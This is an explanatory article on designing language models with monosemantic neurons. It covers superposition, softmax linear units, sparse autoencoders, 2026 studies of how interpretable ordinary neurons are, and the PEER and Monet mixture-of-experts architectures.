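# Designing language models whose individual neurons are monosemantic

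## Why neurons mix concepts, and the case for designing models in which they do not

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody chooses them individually, so its developers cannot say in detail how it arrives at its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's parts, and the neuron is the obvious part to start with. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could label the neurons and then read the connections between them much as a programmer reads code with sensible variable names. But most neurons in language models have appeared to respond to several unrelated things, and much of the field gave up reading them directly.

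A smaller line of work changes the network instead. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic replaced the function that neurons apply to their input with one called the softmax linear unit. Monet, a design from 2024, builds its layers out of a very large number of tiny expert networks. OpenAI followed in 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, which lack most of the usual connections. Each design was motivated by a particular account of why neurons mix concepts. Since 2026 researchers have disagreed about whether that account is right and how much ordinary neurons mix concepts.

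### What a neuron does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and then adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Between them sit MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which work on each token separately, and the hidden units of an MLP layer are its neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the whole operation in two lines:

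m = φ(W_in h + b_in)

output = W_out m + b_out

Here h is the token's residual stream and m is the list of neuron activations. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, adds a constant, and passes the result through the activation function φ to get its activation, a single number. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, its column of W_out, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so the context affects only how much of the vector is added. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

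The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a gated variant, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums, applies the activation function to one and multiplies the result by the other. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the two signs correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input. Recent studies therefore count each gated neuron as two units, called "poles".

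*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for studying single neurons rather than other combinations of the numbers in a layer. If someone multiplied the residual stream by an invertible matrix and put the inverse matrix in front of everything that reads the stream, the model's outputs would be identical, but each entry in the stream would mean something else. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a single entry to be meaningful. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons in this way before it would change the function the layer computes. This makes the neurons a distinct set of axes, which the field calls a privileged basis. Concepts need not lie along those axes, but it makes sense to ask whether they do.

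Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single feature, or property of the input that the network represents. Early work on image models found neurons that respond to curves, and one team spent two papers on a handful of them, gathering seven lines of evidence that they really detect curves. Another neuron was polysemantic, responding to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Elhage and colleagues concede that a cat's paw and the front of a car might share some deep property that people miss, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network put several unrelated features into one neuron.

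### Superposition

The prevailing explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Polysemanticity could also occur in a network with as many neurons as features, if the network failed to align each feature with a single neuron.

A layer with two units and three features to store is enough to show the idea. Draw the features as three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

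A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The layer's state is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of that state with the feature's arrow and applies ReLU. When only A is present, the dot products are 1 for A and −½ for B and C. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the readings are exact. Features that are present together distort each other's readings, an effect called interference. When A and B are present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so both features come through at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

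How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of inputs. A layer restricted to perpendicular arrows would have room for only two features and would lose the third every time it occurred, making its average squared error about sixty times larger. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and dropping the third feature is the better choice. Most properties of text are rare (few passages are about any given city or chemical), which is why the hypothesis seemed plausible for language models in particular.

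Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using the rule x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, the less important features entered superposition first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition because they could not filter out the interference.

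In the three-arrow example, the first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither has a clean meaning to someone inspecting neurons, although the layer as a whole stores the features in an orderly way. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which each feature would have its own neuron, but they also said it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over. That has not been settled. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

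### Two responses

One response is to leave the model as it is and look for the hidden features afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them nonzero, and to rebuild the original activations accurately from that list. On the three-arrow layer, a successful SAE would have three units, one each for A, B and C. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to use its sparse list to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

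The other response is to build a model that needs no such translation. In the paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues compare interpretability research to taking apart an unfamiliar machine, but point out that "we're also the hardware designers". Just as a chip designer can add instructions that make programs easier to follow, a network designer could choose components that make the network's computation easier to follow. They suspected that preventing superposition during training would be easier than undoing it later.

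Problems with SAEs have since added to the argument. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the remainder goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. A learned feature can also split into several narrower ones, or fail to activate in some cases it should cover because another feature covers them instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic worry in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that explanations based on learned features may partly reflect abstractions the SAE imposed.

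Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence for that worry when they trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and some 7,600 of those were near copies of single MLP neurons. Most of the remaining features differed between runs and had moved less from their random starting values. Many of these were still interpretable, so a feature can make sense to a human reader and still exist only because of the random seed. Even a perfect dictionary would not solve every problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features still interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so large connections can appear between features that are never active together.

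SAEs do have the advantage of working on models that already exist, including the ones people use. A redesigned architecture has to perform well enough for people to adopt it, and the superposition hypothesis predicts that this will be hard. If networks perform well for their size because they pack features together, then giving each feature its own neuron means representing fewer features or using a bigger network. Elhage and colleagues hoped that many architectures perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easily people can read them. But Gao and colleagues concede that their weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Researchers may still learn something from a readable model that performs much worse, but it does not make the models in use any more transparent.

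### How readable ordinary neurons already are

Judging a design for monosemantic neurons requires knowing how interpretable ordinary neurons are, and the older estimates were very low. Cammarata cites two from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

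Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the original picture of polysemantic neurons but now thinks the field misread it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and the auditors could not yet explain 2–4%. On this account, much apparent mixing is a neuron's original concept extending to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

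The essay's most striking claim is that retraining InceptionV1, the image model on which early researchers did much of their work, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Almost none had been interpretable before. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same and added architectural improvements that other people had invented to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general, and did not take on unrelated ones. If that holds for language models, interpretable neurons are a side effect of better engineering, and the penalty that the superposition hypothesis predicts may not exist. But the controlled experiment used an image model. Cammarata says the 90% figure for language depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one concept. A stricter reader could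 count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether studies look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. The older studies mostly collected the texts that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks mixed if judged by these inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the token "John", since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

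That is a much lower rate of mixing than the older studies suggested, but it is also an easier standard, because a neuron can fire on any number of different texts but has only one output vector, which it can add or subtract. Whether the inputs or the output matter more depends on the purpose. Someone tracing why a model answered "John" wants to know what the neuron contributed, but someone trying to detect password cracking needs a neuron that doesn't also fire on Bible study. When Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

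In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's firings by the circuits it took part in. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts active for each token, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by just 2.9%. Most of a neuron's confusing behavior happens when it is weakly active, so this result suggests that an interpreter can ignore much of it. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.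 However, the test compared those passages with random text, and it is harder to tell them from similar passages on which the neuron does not fire.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how distinctive the activating examples of neurons and transcoder features are, both for the strongest activations and across the whole range. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features for the strongest activations but clearly worse across the whole range. Some narrow concepts also had no dedicated neuron. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time. The chosen neuron almost never did, except in one mixture-of-experts model, where the rate was 20.1%.

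Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons it takes to produce one behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which call for a plural verb, and scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural. Then they kept the top-scoring neurons and froze all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, as sparse a set as SAE features gave. Neurons had done far worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, where the axes are not privileged. Using the neurons' activations instead shrank the circuits about a hundredfold, and a better scoring method closed the rest of the gap. The result does not show that the 200 neurons are monosemantic, since each may do something quite different in other sentences. Arora and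 colleagues also say that thorough circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the 2.9% allowance from Tigges and colleagues. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, that is, models without experts. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and this number is what matters for understanding a whole prediction. These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues, which only had to account for a choice between two verb forms, while the neurons inneratom-ai counted had to preserve nearly everything the model predicts.

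Dravid and colleagues found a similar split when they looked for neurons that fire in the same pattern in separately trained models. These shared neurons tended to be monosemantic. Their number grew roughly as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared falls by more than half. The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, but the other neurons, a growing majority, still mixed concepts.

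The results from mixture-of-experts models need separate care. Tigges and colleagues left the "shared expert", which processes every token, unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. Expert neurons also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering of the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before.

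## Softmax Linear Units: an activation function that favors single neurons

By 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers had worked out how small transformers without MLP layers operate, but despite considerable effort they had made almost no progress on understanding the first MLP layer of any model. The 2026 studies that found ordinary neurons fairly readable had not yet been done. Elhage and colleagues decided to change the activation function so that a feature stored on one neuron would pass through the layer at nearly full strength and a feature spread over many neurons would shrink.

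### How the function works

Their baseline models followed the design of GPT-3, and like many transformers they used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it works here like a dimmer switch. A neuron with a large positive input passes nearly all of it on, and a neuron with a large negative input passes on almost nothing. Each neuron's dimmer depends only on that neuron's own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, puts a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

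SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by the sum of them all. The scaling factors across the layer therefore always add up to 1, so one neuron's factor can rise only if others fall. Barez and colleagues liken this to lateral inhibition, in which an active nerve cell suppresses the activity of its neighbors.

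Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with a layer of four neurons:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.79, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

In the first line, the two large entries keep almost half their size while the small ones nearly vanish. GeLU would have turned each 1 into about 0.85 regardless of the other entries. The other two lines show why the function should discourage superposition. A feature on one neuron keeps 95% of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over all four keeps only a quarter. Spread evenly over a layer of 400 neurons, it would keep 0.25%. Training with this function should therefore push a network to give its important features their own neurons.

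### The performance cost and the repair

SoLU by itself made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Larger models lost more performance than small ones. The superposition hypothesis predicts a performance loss of this kind.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each entry, divides the results by their standard deviation, and usually applies a learned scale and offset. They hoped it would keep the activations at a sensible scale and make training easier. With this change, the performance penalty disappeared. They trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and LayerNorm and one ordinary, at sizes from one layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They then converted each difference in loss into an equivalent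 difference in model size. Every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the figure for the largest was 1.01. Scores on standard tests were also similar overall, with SoLU somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

SoLU and GeLU models with equal scores can still work differently inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) tested this by "stitching", which joins the early layers of one trained model to the later layers of another through a linear map. Joining a SoLU model's early layers to a GeLU model's later layers consistently gave a higher loss than the reverse, a difference that ordinary benchmarks do not easily reveal.

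The repair also undid part of what SoLU was supposed to do. A layer of four neurons might receive a feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), or a feature spread over all four, (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The single-neuron pattern starts out twice as long as the spread-out one, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. SoLU raises that ratio to six. But LayerNorm then gives every list of four numbers the same length (2 here), so the two patterns end up equally strong and the spread-out pattern returns to its original values. Elhage and colleagues inspected the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out pattern is still weak.

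The algebra leads to the same conclusion. LayerNorm gives the same result if every entry in its input is multiplied by the same positive number, and the softmax denominator is one number shared by the whole layer. It therefore cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σ exp(xᵢ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model trained with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. The softmax division, which makes neurons compete for a fixed total, changes the activations researchers examine but not what later layers receive.

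Large activations still have an advantage, because the exponential grows steeply and LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation that the largest entries dominate. Adding the two patterns together gives the input (5, −1, 1, −1), which SoLU and LayerNorm turn into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). This is almost exactly what the single-neuron feature produces alone, so the spread-out feature has nearly vanished. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active.

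Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity, since the models improved once they could superpose features again. But they had first added LayerNorm because a softmax over thousands of neurons can shrink a layer's output to almost nothing. That could make a network hard to train however it stores its features, so correcting it may also have improved performance. The performance figures fit both explanations, though Elhage and colleagues believe that superposition accounts for at least part of the improvement.

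### How many neurons people could interpret

To test whether SoLU made neurons more readable, Elhage and colleagues compared 60 randomly chosen neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five model sizes. The evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

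In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons were judged interpretable. At 64 layers the gap was smaller, with 33% of ordinary neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons judged interpretable. With 60 neurons of each kind, the two results differ by about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The 25-point gap in the smaller models is much harder to attribute to chance because it appeared at four model sizes.

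Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit weakened in the largest model. Its neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, or something about training very deep networks may have reduced SoLU's effect. The researchers had seen some signs of the first explanation. Either way, the result was discouraging for a method meant for large models.

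In a control experiment, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of SoLU's apparent improvement probably came from the LayerNorm. The size of the improvement also depended on the evaluator. All three evaluators judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one judged only about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. That evaluator seemed less willing to overlook weak firings.

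SoLU helped the researchers interpret layers that they had been unable to read. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Neurons in such a model act almost directly on the prediction of the next token, so the researchers could check their interpretation against the neuron's output weights. The neuron raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words, which fit the interpretation. The early layers of larger models contained three separate neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English word. Neurons near the output often helped to spell out words in pieces. For example, one fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

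Other researchers tested interpretability methods on SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) took a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer and built a graph for each neuron, showing the token sequences that activate it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the graphs predicted activations well in early layers but less well in later ones. They also describe SoLU models as uncommon, so explanations that depend on them do not apply to most language models in use.

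### What the strongest activations leave out

Because LayerNorm can enlarge weak activations, the features that SoLU suppressed may be found there after LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues compared passages that activated each neuron at different strengths, before and after the extra LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages failed to fit the interpretation after LayerNorm, especially among the weaker activations.

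Elhage and colleagues looked more closely at one neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" and "right" after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large, and it is what we would expect if spread-out features were passing through the layer as small activations. The researchers worried that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could mistakenly believe they had found all the features.

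The blinded test could not have detected the problem, because evaluators saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. After publication, they added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make large activations monosemantic. SoLU is such a design, so it can raise the score by moving unrelated features out of the range that evaluators see. Tigges and colleagues later found that an ordinary model can lose most of its weak activations with little harm to its predictions, but this may not hold for SoLU models, whose LayerNorm magnifies weak activations when no strong ones are present.

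Anthropic judged neurons differently in a later study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from each. A blinded rater scored each interval against an overall explanation of the neuron. Ordinary neurons received a median score of 0, the figure Cammarata's essay cites. The study used a one-layer model with ReLU neurons, so the score is not direct evidence about SoLU. It does show how much the choice of passages and the rater's standard can matter, since evaluators using only top examples had accepted about a third of ordinary neurons.

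### Why Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues at first expected that a model without superposition was possible but would perform badly, though they thought even such a model would be valuable for research. After more experiments, they abandoned the approach because removing superposition did not make the neurons monosemantic.

Bricken and colleagues took activation sparsity to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such a model because it requires combinations of active neurons, yet individual neurons responded to several different things. They traced this to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that language models are trained to minimize. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A perfect prediction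 has a loss of 0, a fifty-fifty guess between two tokens has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a uniform guess over 1,000 tokens has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91.

Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are two equally common contexts, one always followed by one token and the other always followed by a different token. Whenever the neuron is off, the model assigns equal probability to 1,000 tokens, because it has no other information.

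- If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that context perfectly at a cost of 0 but pays 6.91 in the second. The average is 3.45 nats.
- If the neuron fires in both contexts and gives each of the two tokens a probability of one half, the model pays 0.69 in both. The average is 0.69 nats.

The polysemantic neuron is far better. If there were more contexts of the same kind, the total loss would keep falling as the neuron responded to more of them, until it covered about 368. Beyond that, the extra confusion among the contexts it already covers would outweigh the benefit to a new one.

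Bricken and colleagues' own example uses four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token. If a neuron fires only on A, the model has to guess among the other three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron still gives the lower loss, but its advantage is smaller here because the model makes a better guess when the neuron is off.

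The preference depends on the loss function. If the model minimized the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements of the four contexts would have a loss of exactly 0.5, and training would not favor the polysemantic one. Language models are not trained on squared error, but SAEs are. This was part of the argument for leaving the language model unchanged and separating its features afterwards.

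Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, the median score on the interpretability rubric was 12, and they regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. One of the features fired on base64 text, as the SoLU neuron had. The most similar neuron in the ordinary model also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and its activations had a correlation of only 0.18 with the feature's. The SAE could thus recover a concept that had a single neuron in the SoLU model, without any change to the language model. But replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss.

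Bricken and colleagues concluded from their experiments and the cross-entropy argument that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that a neuron should respond to several contexts when the alternative is to ignore some of them. It gives no reason for those contexts to be unrelated. If two contexts lead to the same next token, one neuron can respond to both without increasing the loss. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found is a plausible example.

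The argument also depends on neurons being scarce. If the model in the two-context example had a second neuron, each context could have its own, and the loss would fall to zero. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) similarly found that small networks trained on artificial tasks became more monosemantic when they had more neurons per layer, though they also took more computation. When few features were present at once, changing the learning rate or the neurons' starting biases made some of these networks more monosemantic without making them perform worse. Training can therefore reach a polysemantic solution even when an equally good monosemantic one exists.

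## Monet and other models built from very many small experts

Training can lead a neuron to serve several contexts when its layer has too few neurons to give each context its own. A wider MLP layer has more neurons, but an ordinary model has to compute all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer avoids most of that computation by using a router to select only a few experts per token. The layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a routing score. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a layer is mathematically equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are switched off for any given token. If the experts were numerous and narrow enough, each might hold a single concept, and researchers could see which concepts the model was using from the router's choices.

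Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested part of this idea on toy networks. They divided 20 hidden units among 4, 10 or 20 experts, keeping the total number of parameters the same. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The undivided network reconstructed its input more accurately, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Less superposition does not guarantee readable neurons, however. For example, two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interfere because they are perpendicular, but each of the two neurons responds to both features.

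Ordinary MoE language models have between eight and a few hundred experts per layer, far fewer than the concepts that occur in text. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) argues that each expert therefore has to cover unrelated topics. It found no expert in the open model OLMoE whose routing score for one academic subject was at least twice its score for any other. The small number of experts may not be the only cause, since *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that training rewards a router for sending dissimilar topics to the same expert, because topics that rarely occur together interfere little with each other. Developers also often penalize uneven use of the experts, which pushes the router to split a common topic among several of them.

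### PEER: a million experts with one neuron each

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, made the experts as small as possible. In this design, PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), each expert has a single neuron:

e(x) = σ(u · x) v

Here x is the token's residual stream, u holds the neuron's input weights, σ is the activation function and v is the vector the neuron adds to the stream. The layer has 1,024 × 1,024 such experts, a little over a million.

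Comparing every token with a million experts would be slow, so PEER arranges the experts in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Each row and column has a key, which is a short list of numbers. The router turns the token into a query and compares one half with the row keys and the other half with the column keys. An expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The router keeps the best 16 rows and the best 16 columns, scores only the 256 experts where they cross, and runs the top 16. No expert outside these 256 can score higher than the 16 chosen, because if an expert's row is not among the best 16, at least 16 experts in the same column score at least as high, and the same reasoning applies to columns. Eight routing heads each do this search with their own query, so up to 128 neurons run on each token.

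He wanted efficiency and did not study interpretability. With the same computing budget, a model with one PEER layer in the middle had a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, versus 18.31 for an ordinary model and 17.12 for one with a conventional MoE layer of 128 experts. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The drawback is that memory use grows in proportion to the number of experts. Park and colleagues calculate that a million experts in a model with 2,048 residual channels need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Putting them in every layer of a model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token would add about 103 billion parameters.

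### Monet: experts made from shared halves

Monet reduces the memory by storing half-experts and combining them. In its "horizontal" version, each layer stores 512 first halves, which read the residual stream, and 512 second halves, which write to it. Any first half can pair with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half and Vⱼ and cⱼ to the second. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model each expert has 16 hidden neurons. Storing all the experts separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer, while storing the halves takes about 34 million. The first halves together contain 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, as many as an ordinary MLP layer of that model size would have.

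The "vertical" version cuts each expert the other way. Each half contributes eight of the 16 hidden neurons and writes to half of the residual channels, using the other half's eight neurons as well as its own.

For each head, the router gives scores pᵢ to a few first halves and qⱼ to a few second halves. Expert (i, j), which combines first half i with second half j, gets the score pᵢqⱼ. A head that gives two first halves 0.6 and 0.4 and two second halves 0.7 and 0.3 runs four experts, with scores of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. A single head cannot run experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also running (1, 2) and (2, 1), but one head could select (1, 1) and another (2, 2).

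Park and colleagues added two terms to the usual training loss. The first penalizes uneven use of the halves across many tokens, so that the router does not send most tokens to the same few. The second penalizes spreading the routing for a single token over many halves. It is 1 minus the highest routing score, averaged over heads and over the two kinds of half, so a top score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.1. At the chosen strength, the two terms lowered the second penalty from 0.611 to 0.497, and the average benchmark score rose slightly, from 0.505 to 0.510.

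### Whether a pair is a separate unit

Park and colleagues rearrange the sum over experts to make the horizontal version fast to compute. The same algebra shows what a Monet expert is. For one head, the layer's output is

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼ [Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ]

The factor Vⱼ does not depend on i, and the scores pᵢ add up to 1, so the sum splits into two steps:

z = Σᵢ pᵢ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ)

output = Σⱼ qⱼ (Vⱼz + cⱼ)

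The head combines the activations of the selected first halves into one list of 16 numbers, z. Every selected second half then takes z as its input. The model never needs to compute the output of an individual expert (i, j).

A pair has no weights of its own. Adjusting Vⱼ to improve one expert during training also changes the 511 others that share that second half. The layer can therefore express 262,144 different functions, but it cannot learn them independently, and the count is weak evidence of how many separate concepts the layer can store. A researcher can still remove a single pair by deleting its term from the double sum, as Park and colleagues did in their experiments. The two-step shortcut then no longer works, and both halves remain active in their other pairs.

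Each label on a Monet expert covers more than one pair, because the model reuses each routing decision in four layers to save computation. For example, "expert 48,936 in group 4" refers to the same grid position in four layers, with different weights in each. Monet also computes all the first halves for every token, so it loses the usual computational saving of an MoE model. The 1.4-billion-parameter version needs about 8% more computation than a comparable Llama model.

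### What Monet achieved

Park and colleagues trained Monet and Llama-style models of similar total size on the same 100 billion tokens. They tested the models on eight standard benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. At 1.4 billion parameters, the vertical Monet averaged 0.478, the horizontal Monet 0.463, and the Llama-style model 0.484. The vertical Monet came within about 0.01 of the Llama-style model at the other two sizes, 850 million and 4.1 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the MLP outputs of Google's Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions, Gemma's average fell from 0.571 to 0.473.

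They then removed experts to test whether specific knowledge would disappear. In a Monet trained on code, they counted an expert as a Python expert if its routing score for Python was at least twice its score for any other language. They measured programming ability by pass@100, the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes a problem's tests. Removing the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 percentage points and the scores for five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. The altered model wrote something resembling a C program when asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string.

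To reduce toxic language, the researchers removed experts whose routing scores correlated with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 0.926 to 0.768, while average benchmark performance stayed at 0.478. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 0.564 and performance to 0.467.

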